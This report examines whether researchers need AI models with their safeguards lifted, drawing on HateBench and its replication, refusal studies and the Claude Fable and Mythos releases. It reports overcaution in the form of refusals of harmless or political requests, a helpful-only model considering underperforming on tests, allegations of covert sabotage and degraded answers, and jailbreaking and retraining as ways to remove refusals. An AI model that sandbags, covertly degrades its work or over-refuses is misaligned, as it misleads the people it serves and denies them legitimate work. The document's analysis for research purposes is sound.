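# Researcher access to AI models without safeguards: hate speech, misinformation and dangerous role-play

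## The safeguards on AI models and the ways they can be lifted

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add safeguards to keep them from producing harmful output. These range from training that makes a model decline certain requests to rules that let the company close a customer's account. The safeguards also hinder some research. People who study hate speech need abusive text to test the software that detects it. Misinformation researchers need false or slanted articles to show to volunteers, and those who study dangerous role-play want to know what a chatbot does when a user asks it to play a character such as an extremist recruiter or an abusive partner. Some argue that independent researchers must therefore be able to lift or bypass a model's safeguards. How drastic that would be depends a good deal on which safeguard they mean.

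Safeguards limited the hateful text that a group at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam could collect when it repeated an earlier test called HateBench. Platforms filter posts with hate speech detectors trained mostly on human writing, and HateBench measured how well these detectors handle machine-written hate. For *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) sent nine models requests about 34 identity groups, half for hostile text and half for neutral or friendly text. They sent each request once in plain form and twice inside a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply where its safeguards should have stopped it. With three repeats, each model received 1,836 requests. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, produced no hateful text and declined 1,521 times. GPT-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also produced none. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model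 from the French company Mistral, wrote 1,253 hateful samples and declined six times.

GPT-5-nano refused more requests than the 918 that asked for hostile text, so at least 603 of its refusals must have been replies to requests for neutral or friendly text. The most likely cause is the jailbreak wording, which surrounded two thirds of the requests and may trigger a refusal whatever text is requested. If so, the group lost harmless samples, which plain requests would have supplied, by trying to get round the safeguards.

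### How a model learns to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers make a model. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and the model learns to predict what comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not follow instructions, so it may respond to a question with more questions. It also reproduces whatever patterns its training text contained, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists misinformation and toxicity among the usual results.

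Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model pairs of requests and good answers. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each successive word in the example answer more probable. The developer teaches refusals the same way, by mixing in harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Few of these are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then answered about 95% of toxic requests safely. Refusal is a learned pattern in the weights like any other, with no separate mechanism controlling it, and further training on different examples can overwrite it.

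A second stage, reinforcement learning, scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI trained its older models to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company changed the reward for GPT-5. Each answer to a safety-related request got a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward was *h* × *s*. A useful answer that seriously breaks the content rules gets zero. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might get 0.2, while a general overview without the dangerous details might get 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the overview.

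That is probably better for the public, but it makes research harder. A lab can count open refusals and set them aside, but it may mistake a softened answer for the best the model can do and include it in a dataset. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, therefore count as a refusal any reply that openly or implicitly fails to engage with the request, including one that steers the conversation elsewhere. Models also sometimes state a refusal and then supply the content anyway, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, coded what a model delivered and ignored what it announced. They put 200 harmful requests to 16 models and found full compliance in 17% of cases and partial compliance in another 4%.

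### Four layers of safeguards

Trained refusals are the safeguard most users encounter. The developer controls them, and customers have no setting to turn them off. To remove them cleanly, the developer has to supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was trained to follow instructions but either never learned to refuse harmful ones or had that training removed. AI companies routinely use such versions internally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several helpful-only snapshots of the model to track how its capabilities for catastrophic harm were developing. A company may well already have the version a researcher asks for.

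Classifiers are separate programs that scan requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The company that runs the service controls them. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the developer writes categories of harmful and harmless content, uses them to generate a large set of artificial examples, and trains the classifiers on those examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later design in which a classifier that needs little computing power checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more.

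Switching off a classifier leaves the model's own refusals in place. In the test by Li and colleagues, a safety filter blocked the request in only 2% of cases, and nearly all the other non-compliance came from the models themselves, so the results would have been much the same without the filters. This understates what filters do, because a filter that reads answers has nothing to block when the model has already refused. Without those refusals, it might block far more. When a classifier does block something, the researcher often sees only an empty reply. Most of the blocks in *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to recognise harmful jokes, took this form, particularly those from Google's Gemini models. The benchmark scored every empty reply as a verdict of "harmful". This hardly mattered there, because empty replies made up well under 1% of the samples, but in a study with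 more of them it would credit the model with judgements it never made.

The usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model, and the company enforces it through their accounts. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a suspected violation can lead to a warning, a limit on use, a suspension or the end of access, though running into a block does not by itself count as a violation. An exemption from the policy can protect a customer from these penalties, but it does not change the model's answers.

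The policy restricts research more in some fields than in others. Anthropic bars customers from using its products to "incite, facilitate, or promote" hateful behaviour. Posts that never leave a laboratory arguably do none of these, but the section has no research exemption, unlike the section on computer intrusion, which expressly allows authorised security research. The disinformation section is stricter. It covers creating misleading material as well as spreading it, and its exception is for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. A researcher who has the model write a false news story therefore has a weaker case for being within the policy than one testing a hate speech filter. For role-play, the policy bans erotic chats and any sexual role-play that involves minors, but has no general ban on playing a villain. Customers also may not train an AI model on the outputs without prior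 authorisation, which would apply to a lab that used its machine-written posts to build a better filter rather than only to test an existing one.

The last layer limits retraining and inspection of the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers exchange text with the model through a website or a programming interface. Some developers sell retraining on their own terms. These limits protect trade secrets as much as the public. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deep access could help someone reconstruct a model's design or even its weights. A researcher who gets past these limits can study the internal signals behind an answer or train new behaviour into the model.

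Permission to retrain a model also lets a researcher remove its trained refusals. With enough data and retraining, anyone can undo the safeguards in any model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Developers can create lasting gaps in some of a model's knowledge by leaving whole areas of science out of the pre-training text. The evidence reviewed in the paper suggests that this does not work for toxicity. My guess, which is not from the paper, is that hostile language is too ordinary a part of writing for its removal to last.

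### What "unconstrained access" can mean

Calls for unconstrained or unfiltered access rarely specify a layer, and at least five different arrangements fit the phrase.

| Arrangement | What the researcher gains | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the usage policy | No warnings or bans for the agreed work | Trained refusals and classifiers |
| Classifiers switched off | Requests and answers pass unscreened | Trained refusals; the usage policy, unless the developer waives it |
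| Helpful-only model | A model that follows harmful instructions | Classifiers, if the developer leaves them on; logging and the power to withdraw access |
| Permission to retrain | The means to remove refusals or train in new behaviour | The developer's control of the servers, and any checks on the training data |
| Possession of the weights | Full control of a copy, including its internals | Refusals already in the weights, until someone removes them; the law |

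The first two would have done little for the Potsdam group, because the models themselves refused its requests. An exemption would have protected the group's account but added nothing to its dataset.

Having the model's weights is the most far-reaching arrangement and also the most common, because many developers publish theirs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. The developer may include a filter, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable it. The developer also cannot monitor what people do with their copies or take a release back. When testers found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

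However, a downloaded model still refuses requests until somebody changes it. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b gave Becker and colleagues no hateful text and refused 1,520 times, one fewer than the closed GPT-5-nano. Mistral-7B-Instruct is also open-weight, so the large difference between it and gpt-oss-20b comes from how their developers trained them, not from the publication of the weights.

Academics already use both open-weight and closed models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 42,019 papers on language technology published since 2023 and found that 53.6% used at least one open-weight model and 47.8% used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The open models tend to be small, with a median of 8 billion parameters (weights). The demand for reduced-safeguard access, meaning permitted use of a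 model with some or all safeguards off, therefore in practice mostly concerns the large closed models.

### Permission and bypass

A researcher can get the same hateful paragraph by using a helpful-only model supplied by the developer or by jailbreaking a model through an ordinary account. When the developer supplies the model, it knows who has access and can attach conditions. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization", so a researcher who does it without permission puts their account at risk. Researchers can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. The developer can't control this case by case once it has published the weights, though a licence may still set terms.

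Bypassing safeguards is also an unreliable way to collect data. The original HateBench study got 312 hateful samples from GPT-4. When Becker and colleagues tried the same two jailbreaks on the version of GPT-4 available to them, they got none. Only one of the two still worked on GPT-3.5, where the number of hateful samples fell from 1,079 to 455. They attribute the drop to fixes by OpenAI. A method that depends on an unfixed flaw may stop working before anyone can repeat the study.

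Permission goes mainly to professional evaluators, such as the safety lab Apollo Research, and to government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The terms of such deals are seldom public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts that let the developer influence the timing and scope of an assessment and what the assessors publish. Anthropic also reserves the right to adapt its use restrictions for certain government customers, and it may adjust safeguards for applicants in selected domains. The two programmes it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

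European rules push towards more access, but only for a narrow group. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to give external evaluators adequate access, which can include the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). This access is meant for qualified specialists who assess systemic risks under strict security and confidentiality rules. That description does not obviously fit a university group that wants hateful posts to test a filter, a campaign group collecting examples of election falsehoods, or a journalist checking what a companion chatbot will say to a teenager. They generally start with an ordinary account or a downloaded model, like everyone else.

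## Whether the research question requires lifting safeguards

A university group, a campaign group and a journalist may all ask for a model without safeguards while wanting to find out quite different things. For some of their questions an ordinary account is the better tool. The case for letting researchers bypass safeguards therefore has to show more than that refusals get in the way. It rests on five premises:

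1. The public needs to know how AI models behave when people want hate speech, misinformation or dangerous role-play from them.
2. Developers' own tests do not supply that knowledge.
3. Safeguards hide the behaviour that researchers want to study.
4. No substitute, such as a downloaded model or text written by people, gives the same knowledge.
5. The knowledge is worth the risk of getting it.

The argument holds for a study only if all five premises are true of it. It fails, for example, if a downloaded model would work just as well.

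### Objections and replies

The public has an interest in how chatbots respond to people who want abuse or lies. It is less obvious that the public needs to know how the same models behave without safeguards, because people use chatbots with the safeguards on. The best argument for testing this is that if somebody finds a jailbreak or the developer relaxes a rule, behaviour that only the developer had seen can reach everyone. Testing without safeguards shows the public how much a model's behaviour depends on them.

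Developers also do a great deal of testing already. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Their 319-page system card includes unflattering results, such as worse responses than earlier models gave in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. An academic with an ordinary account might add little to this. But the company ran most of the tests itself, and it engages outside evaluators mainly for what it calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The card has sections on election integrity and influence campaigns but none devoted to hate speech, though its general tests of harmful requests may cover it. These gaps are a good reason for independent testing, but they don't show that testers need a model without safeguards, since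 testing the public product could fill many of them.

The claim that safeguards hide the behaviour researchers want to study is the weakest of the five, because many studies are about the safeguards themselves. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will write racist jokes for a teenager can find out by seeing whether it refuses. The claim does hold for studies of what a model can write. Researchers can't tell from GPT-5-nano's refusals in the Potsdam replication how vicious its posts would be or whether a filter would catch them.

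Researchers can use substitutes, since the internet holds plenty of hateful and false text and some downloadable models will write more on request. But a finding about a substitute model may not hold for the model a researcher wants to understand. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts. On one set, Qwen-2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the toxic prompts and DeepSeek-R1-7B to 29.71%, although the two models are about the same size.

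Models from the same family were much more alike. On another of the prompt sets, the Llama generations from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B each gave unsafe answers to less than 0.12% of toxic prompts. An open-weight model may therefore be a fair guide to a closed one from the same developer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and closed GPT-5-nano had almost the same number of refusals in the Potsdam test, though one pair of models is weak evidence. Researchers have no such substitute when a developer publishes no weights.

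Whether the knowledge is worth the risk depends on who bears the risk. If abusive material or a working jailbreak leaks from a lab, it will mostly harm people who had no part in the research, while the findings only help if a developer, platform or regulator acts on them. But much of the material adds little to what anyone can already get. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which anyone can download, wrote hateful posts for the Potsdam group and rarely refused. This argument is stronger for hateful posts than for a new jailbreak against a widely used product, so researchers have to weigh the risks and benefits of each study separately.

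### Five research aims

Researchers who ask for fewer safeguards usually have one of five aims, and each calls for something different.

| Aim | Example of a question | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity of the public product | How often does a chatbot write a racist joke when a user asks for one? | The product as the public gets it, with safeguards on |
| Capability | How convincing a false news story can the model write? | The model with safeguards off |
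| Safeguard robustness | How much effort does it take to get past the refusals? | Safeguards on, and permission to attack them |
| Effects on people | Do readers believe the false story a week later? | Suitable material, whatever its source |
| Testing of detectors | Does a platform's filter catch machine-written abuse? | A body of examples |

Testing a model without safeguards gives the wrong result for propensity, meaning how often a model does something under stated conditions. It would show, for example, how often a version unavailable to the public writes racist jokes. Researchers need to record the conditions closely, including the model version, the date and the exact wording, because each can change the result.

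Measuring capability is the only research aim that routinely requires removing safeguards, though not always. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 when experts tested how far it could assist with biological and chemical weapons. For its automated tests on novel weapons, the company used the finished model because it found that refusals did not lower the scores. A university lab can run the same check before asking for special access, since it doesn't need safeguards lifted if the ordinary model does the task in full. Removing refusals also may not reveal everything a model can do. Anthropic saw its helpful-only version consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, although the company thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

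People who study safeguard robustness have no use for a helpful-only model, because it has no safeguards to test. They need the real product and permission to attack it. Anthropic arranged such tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards by the UK's AI Security Institute, its own staff and participants in an external bug bounty, and concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. A tester without permission may stop early for fear of a ban, leaving a weakness that someone else could find.

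In studies of effects on people, volunteers react to the material they are shown, so a study of whether readers believe a false article can use one written by a research assistant. Material for interactive studies is harder to prepare. A chatbot trying to talk volunteers into a conspiracy theory has to answer their objections as they raise them, and a refusal halfway through spoils the session. Such a study needs a model that will keep arguing, though not necessarily one with all its safeguards removed or from a particular company.

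Tests of hate speech detectors are similar. The Potsdam group needed machine-written hate speech and got plenty from the models that complied. It lacked examples from the models that refused, and how much that matters depends on what platforms encounter in practice. If GPT-5-nano almost never writes abuse for anyone, little of its abuse will reach a platform's filter. The gap becomes serious if people outside the lab can make the model comply and the researchers cannot.

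### How refusals can reverse a comparison

Confusing propensity with capability can put two models in the wrong order. The share of requests that end in harmful text has two parts:

harmful output rate = share of requests the model complies with × share of its compliant answers that are harmful

Suppose a researcher sends the same 1,000 hostile requests to two models. Model A complies with 2% of them, and 90% of those answers are harmful. Model B complies with 60%, but its answers tend to be mild, and only 5% of them are harmful.

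- Model A: 2% × 90% = 1.8%, or 18 harmful answers
- Model B: 60% × 5% = 3%, or 30 harmful answers

With safeguards on, B looks worse, and it is worse for a parent choosing a chatbot. If somebody removes the refusals, so that both models comply with everything, and the second factor stays the same, A produces 900 harmful answers and B only 50. A regulator deciding whether the weights are safe to publish would care more about the comparison without refusals, since anyone who downloads a model can remove them.

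The second factor may not stay the same. The 20 requests that A answered are hardly a random sample of the 1,000. They may be the mildest, or oddly worded ones that the refusal training missed. Removing the safeguards can also change how the model writes. Retraining on abusive examples might make its abuse more severe or its writing clumsier. Even without these problems, 20 answers are too few for a precise estimate. A model whose true share of harmful answers was anywhere from about 70% to 97% could plausibly give 18 harmful ones by chance.

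If removing the refusals does not change the answers a model already gave, the safeguards-on test sets limits on how often each model would write harmful text without them. Model A keeps its 18 harmful answers, and the 980 requests it refused could add between 0 and 980 more, so its rate without refusals is between 1.8% and 99.8%. Model B refused only 400 requests, so its rate is between 3% and 43%. If A wrote harmful text for 30% of the requests it had refused, and B for 90%, A would have 312 harmful answers and B 390, so B would still be the worse model. The more a model refuses, the less its public behaviour shows about what it could write, and the stronger the case for a test without refusals.

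Refusal of harmless requests is an even poorer guide. Al Hasan and Biswas compared how often each of their 21 models refused harmless prompts with how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. The correlation was −0.032, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. With only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction would also fit the data, so the result mainly rules out a strong link. The ratings of harm are also unreliable. Two of the 21 models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, also acted as judges. Their ratings largely matched on which harmless prompts a model had refused, but differed a good deal on which answers were unsafe.

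### What refusals reveal

A team that studies refusals has no reason to ask for a model without them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that sends the same material to several models every two weeks and publishes their refusal rates on a website. The material covers 421 social issues. Most come from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 are subjects that earlier research had found heavily censored on the Chinese web. The team collected 3,121 items of Wikipedia text on these issues and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat them, testing DeepSeek in both English and Chinese.

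Any of these models can copy an encyclopedia entry, so when one refuses to, the most likely explanation is a safeguard rather than a lack of skill. The entries are also neutral in tone, so an insult or a false claim in the text is less likely to have triggered the refusal.

Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. Repeated testing also revealed unannounced changes. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more of the material about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 started to refuse text about medication abortion. Dai and colleagues note that Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion pills at about the same time. They present this as a lead for further investigation, which seems right, because timing alone can't show why a model changed. A one-off test in July would have missed both changes, as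 would any test of a model without safeguards.

With safeguards on, Al Hasan and Biswas also found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the family, declined to respond to a message from a user who was proud to be Jewish, saying that a reply might seem discriminatory. Someone studying hate speech might reasonably count such refusals as a harm in themselves, and could study them only in a model that still refuses.

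A larger example, on political criticism, is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the Oversight Board, the quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board put seven questions to ten commercial models from six developers, using standard business services and an Australian internet address. Some questions asked for flyers and poems attacking a government or leader, others for the model's opinion, and others for satire that mentioned violence.

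When the board asked for critical flyers and poems, the models refused 14% of requests about places that permit criticism of the authorities and 34% about places that restrict it. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives the example of Claude, which wrote a pamphlet against President Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against the king of Thailand or China's leader. A general reluctance to write political attacks would not explain the difference between places, because it would have raised both figures.

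On the opinion questions, the board found no significant difference between the two groups of countries in how often the models refused, but the answers differed. The models were more likely to tell users to support permissive governments and more likely to tell them not to protest against restrictive ones, often citing the danger to the protester. A study that measured only refusal rates would have missed this difference.

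The board could not establish the cause of the disparity. It might come from local taboos reflected in the training text, or from a developer training the models to be careful about certain rulers. Asking the models did not help, and the board warns that their explanations are unreliable. Some explanations cited a general rule against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote that kind of flyer about a leader in a freer country. A helpful-only version could narrow down the cause. If it wrote equally harsh flyers about every ruler, the refusal training would be the likely source of the difference. If its flyers about Thailand were still weak, the earlier training text would be the more likely source. Ordinary access was enough to find the disparity, but tracing it to a stage of training would probably require more.

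The wording of a request can also change how often models refuse. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small experiment with 100 items based on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models. In three runs each, four models were asked to turn every harmful request into a safe paraphrase of the same length and technical level. Adding the words "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave partial or degraded answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task.

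This was a quick test of models that have long since been replaced, and newer evidence points the other way. Anthropic measures how often its models refuse coding help for AI safety research, and Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of any it had tested, with Fable 5 only slightly higher. Coding help is a less sensitive request than rewriting harmful text, so both results can be right. Researchers should run a sample of requests with and without a statement of purpose, because a team that always explains itself may be measuring how the model treats researchers rather than ordinary users, who don't explain themselves that way.

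### Limits that users cannot see

A refusal is only useful as data if the researcher can recognise it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had set the model up to answer some requests less well without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording of the system card. The limits applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. By contrast, Fable openly handed suspicious requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8.

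According to the card, the company could do this by altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal signals in a chosen direction, or retraining only a small part of the model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its stated reason was that its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a ban alone would not stop the people most willing to break it.

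Goldman (2026) reported the next day, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that the reaction was quick and mostly hostile. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, wrote that the episode made Anthropic look "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for others. Some AI safety experts who usually side with the company also criticised it. Anthropic soon gave way and apologised for what it called the wrong trade-off.

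Hiding the safeguards had a practical advantage, according to Anthropic's explanation in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. A hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. Under the revised policy, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers who use the API get a refusal with a stated category. This change led to more false alarms. In *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one user describes being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the user would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

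That is a single anecdote, but it shows why researchers may struggle to interpret a poor answer. The model might lack the skill, its training might have led it to hold back, or the company might have deliberately weakened it, and the text alone may not show which. According to Anthropic's revised card, early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. An outside tester who saw those failures would probably have attributed them to a lack of skill. A hidden safeguard could also distort the harmful output rate, because each weakened answer would count as compliance. A dangerous model would then look like the invented Model B, which answers most requests and seldom writes anything harmful.

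The June limits covered AI development, not hate speech, misinformation or role-play. Researchers in those fields are more likely to meet the softened answers that OpenAI trains into its models, which raise a milder form of the same difficulty. Disclosure would be an easier remedy than access for much of this. If each restricted answer carries a notice, a lab can tell safeguards from inability without anyone having to switch the safeguards off. Notices work less well for restraint that a developer has trained into the model itself, because there is no separate program to flag the answer.

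Disclosure also works only if users believe it, and suspicion of Claude continued after the policy ended. In November 2026 a startup founder, Pietro Schirano, alleged that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for AI research. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026), a company spokesman replied that Claude makes mistakes but was not trained to sabotage work. Anthropic also says it removed the undisclosed limits in June and attributes some of the recent reports to overcaution, according to Levytam's *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (2026). Schirano's account does not prove sabotage, but outsiders cannot easily check the company's denial.

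Researchers could study the effect of safeguards by comparing the same model with and without them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so the safeguards are the likely explanation when their scores differ by more than chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3. Anthropic attributes such gaps to the safeguards, including the handover to Opus 4.8. Only people with access to both versions can repeat that comparison on hateful posts or false news stories.

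## Hate speech research and the use of downloadable models

Most hate speech detectors were trained on human posts, so they may miss abuse that a language model words differently. AI companies also use these detectors to filter training text and check what their models write. A model can also produce far more abuse than a person. In one early case, bots running GPT-4chan, a model trained on text from a message board known for racism, published 15,000 posts in a day, about a tenth of the site's total that day. Researchers need machine-written hate speech to test whether a filter would catch such posts.

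### How detectors handle machine-written hate

For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected answers from six models, using the requests and the two jailbreaks that Becker and colleagues later repeated. At least two researchers who specialise in hate speech read each of the 11,016 answers, and a third settled any disagreement. They followed the United Nations definition, under which hate speech attacks or demeans people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. After removing 3,178 refusals, they had 3,641 hateful samples and 4,197 harmless ones.

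They ran eight detectors on these samples and on a collection of posts that people had written on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the text that a detector flags is really hateful) with recall (how much of the hateful text it flags). A perfect detector scores 1. These are the scores of three of the detectors on text from four of the models and from people:

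| Detector | Vicuna | Dolly2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Google) | 0.885 | 0.809 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.909 | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| TweetHate (open source) | 0.949 | 0.787 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |

The detectors generally did better on machine-written text than on human posts, even though they had learned from people. But the test was easy. A model told in one line to say something toxic about a group will usually name the group and insult it, and group names and insults such as "inferior" were the words that most influenced the detectors. Shen and colleagues chose simple requests on purpose and call the result a best case for the detectors.

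GPT-4 was the exception. Perspective scored low on its text because it flagged many harmless samples as hateful, and it rarely made the error researchers were worried about, which was missing hate. It correctly cleared only 46.3% of the 726 harmless samples, which means about 390 false alarms. With that many false alarms, an F1 score of 0.621 is possible only if Perspective caught nearly all of the 321 hateful samples. The harmless samples were not hard for people to judge, since the human labellers agreed with one another more closely on GPT-4's text than on any other model's.

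Swearing probably explains much of this. Of GPT-4's harmless samples, 53% contained profanity, against 17% of GPT-3.5's, and detectors tend to misclassify profanity as hate. GPT-4 does not normally swear when asked to write something positive about a group such as Buddhists, so the jailbreaks are the likely source. In their replication, Becker and colleagues noticed that jailbroken models swear even when their output is not hateful. The jailbreaks also made some answers more hostile than the request. GPT-3.5 produced 1,079 hateful samples in the original study, but only 918 of its requests asked for hostile text, so at least 161 of those samples were answers to neutral or friendly requests.

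Samples collected by jailbreak show how a model writes under the jailbreak, and a detector's score on them may not predict its score on abuse the model wrote in other ways. A helpful-only model would avoid this problem because it follows a plain request. For detector research, that is probably a better argument for permitted access than the number of refusals.

### The replication and its AI judge

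Becker and colleagues added three newer models to the original six and collected 16,524 answers, of which 5,054 were hateful, 5,899 harmless and 5,571 refusals or otherwise unusable.

| Model | Hateful samples, original study | Hateful samples, replication | Refused or unusable, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 201 |
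| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 | 1,521 |
| gpt-oss-20b | not tested | 0 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 | 6 |

The replication misprints GPT-4's original count as 312. The original study reports 321, and GPT-4's answers add up to 1,836 only with that figure.

Both teams used the same versions of four downloadable models, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT, so the weights cannot have changed between the two studies. Yet all four produced more hateful samples in the second study, and OPT produced more than twice as many. Something in the procedure must have differed, most likely the labelling, because Becker and colleagues could not label 16,524 answers by hand and used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, instead.

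The researchers first checked this AI judge on the original samples, where its labels matched the human labels 86.4% of the time. Most of its errors were too strict, with 748 harmless samples labelled hateful and 270 hateful ones labelled harmless. The researchers also labelled 900 of the new answers themselves, 100 from each model, and their labels matched the judge's on 87.6%. The error rates they report imply that the judge labelled about 271 of the 900 answers hateful and the researchers about 231. If the rest of the dataset is similar, the true number of hateful samples is nearer 4,200 than 5,054.

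The judge's labels differed from the researchers' on 36% of OPT's answers, mostly because the judge labelled answers hateful when the researchers did not. They differed on 17% of GPT-4's answers, and in every case the judge had labelled a refusal as a harmless answer. Several hundred of GPT-4's 699 "harmless" samples may therefore be refusals.

None of this casts doubt on the fall in GPT-4's hateful output. The judge's errors pushed the count up for the four frozen models, so a change of labeller can hardly explain why it dropped to zero for GPT-4. The replication suggests that OpenAI blocked the two jailbreaks in a model that otherwise stayed the same, but this is less certain. Shen and colleagues give only general names for the OpenAI models they used, and the company can point those names at a newer version at any time. Becker and colleagues list versions from January and April 2024, so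 the two teams may have tested different models. Anyone using a downloaded model can rule this out by keeping the file.

The judge also complicates the comparison between detectors. On the new dataset, OpenAI's latest detector, omni-Moderation, had the highest F1 score at 0.891, followed by Perspective at 0.835 and TweetHate at 0.824. Becker and colleagues suspect that omni-Moderation had an advantage because OpenAI also made the judge. The results on the original dataset, which has human labels, support this suspicion, with TweetHate scoring 0.844 and omni-Moderation 0.838.

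The replication concludes that detectors still do worse on newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5 than on GPT-3.5. For GPT-5, worse performance can only mean more false alarms, because GPT-5-nano wrote no hate speech for a detector to miss. About three quarters of the hateful samples in the new dataset came from models first released in 2022 or 2023, and the rest came from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The dataset therefore can't show how well detectors would catch hate speech from a leading 2026 model.

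### What a count of zero shows

It is tempting to read GPT-5-nano's zero as proof that the model will not write hate speech. The statistics support something weaker. Suppose that a model writes hateful text with probability *p* each time it gets a request, and that the requests are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no hateful text in *n* requests is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate of hateful answers, *p*, at which the chance of getting none in *n* requests is 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one hateful answer more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. For 1,836 requests, that is 0.16%.

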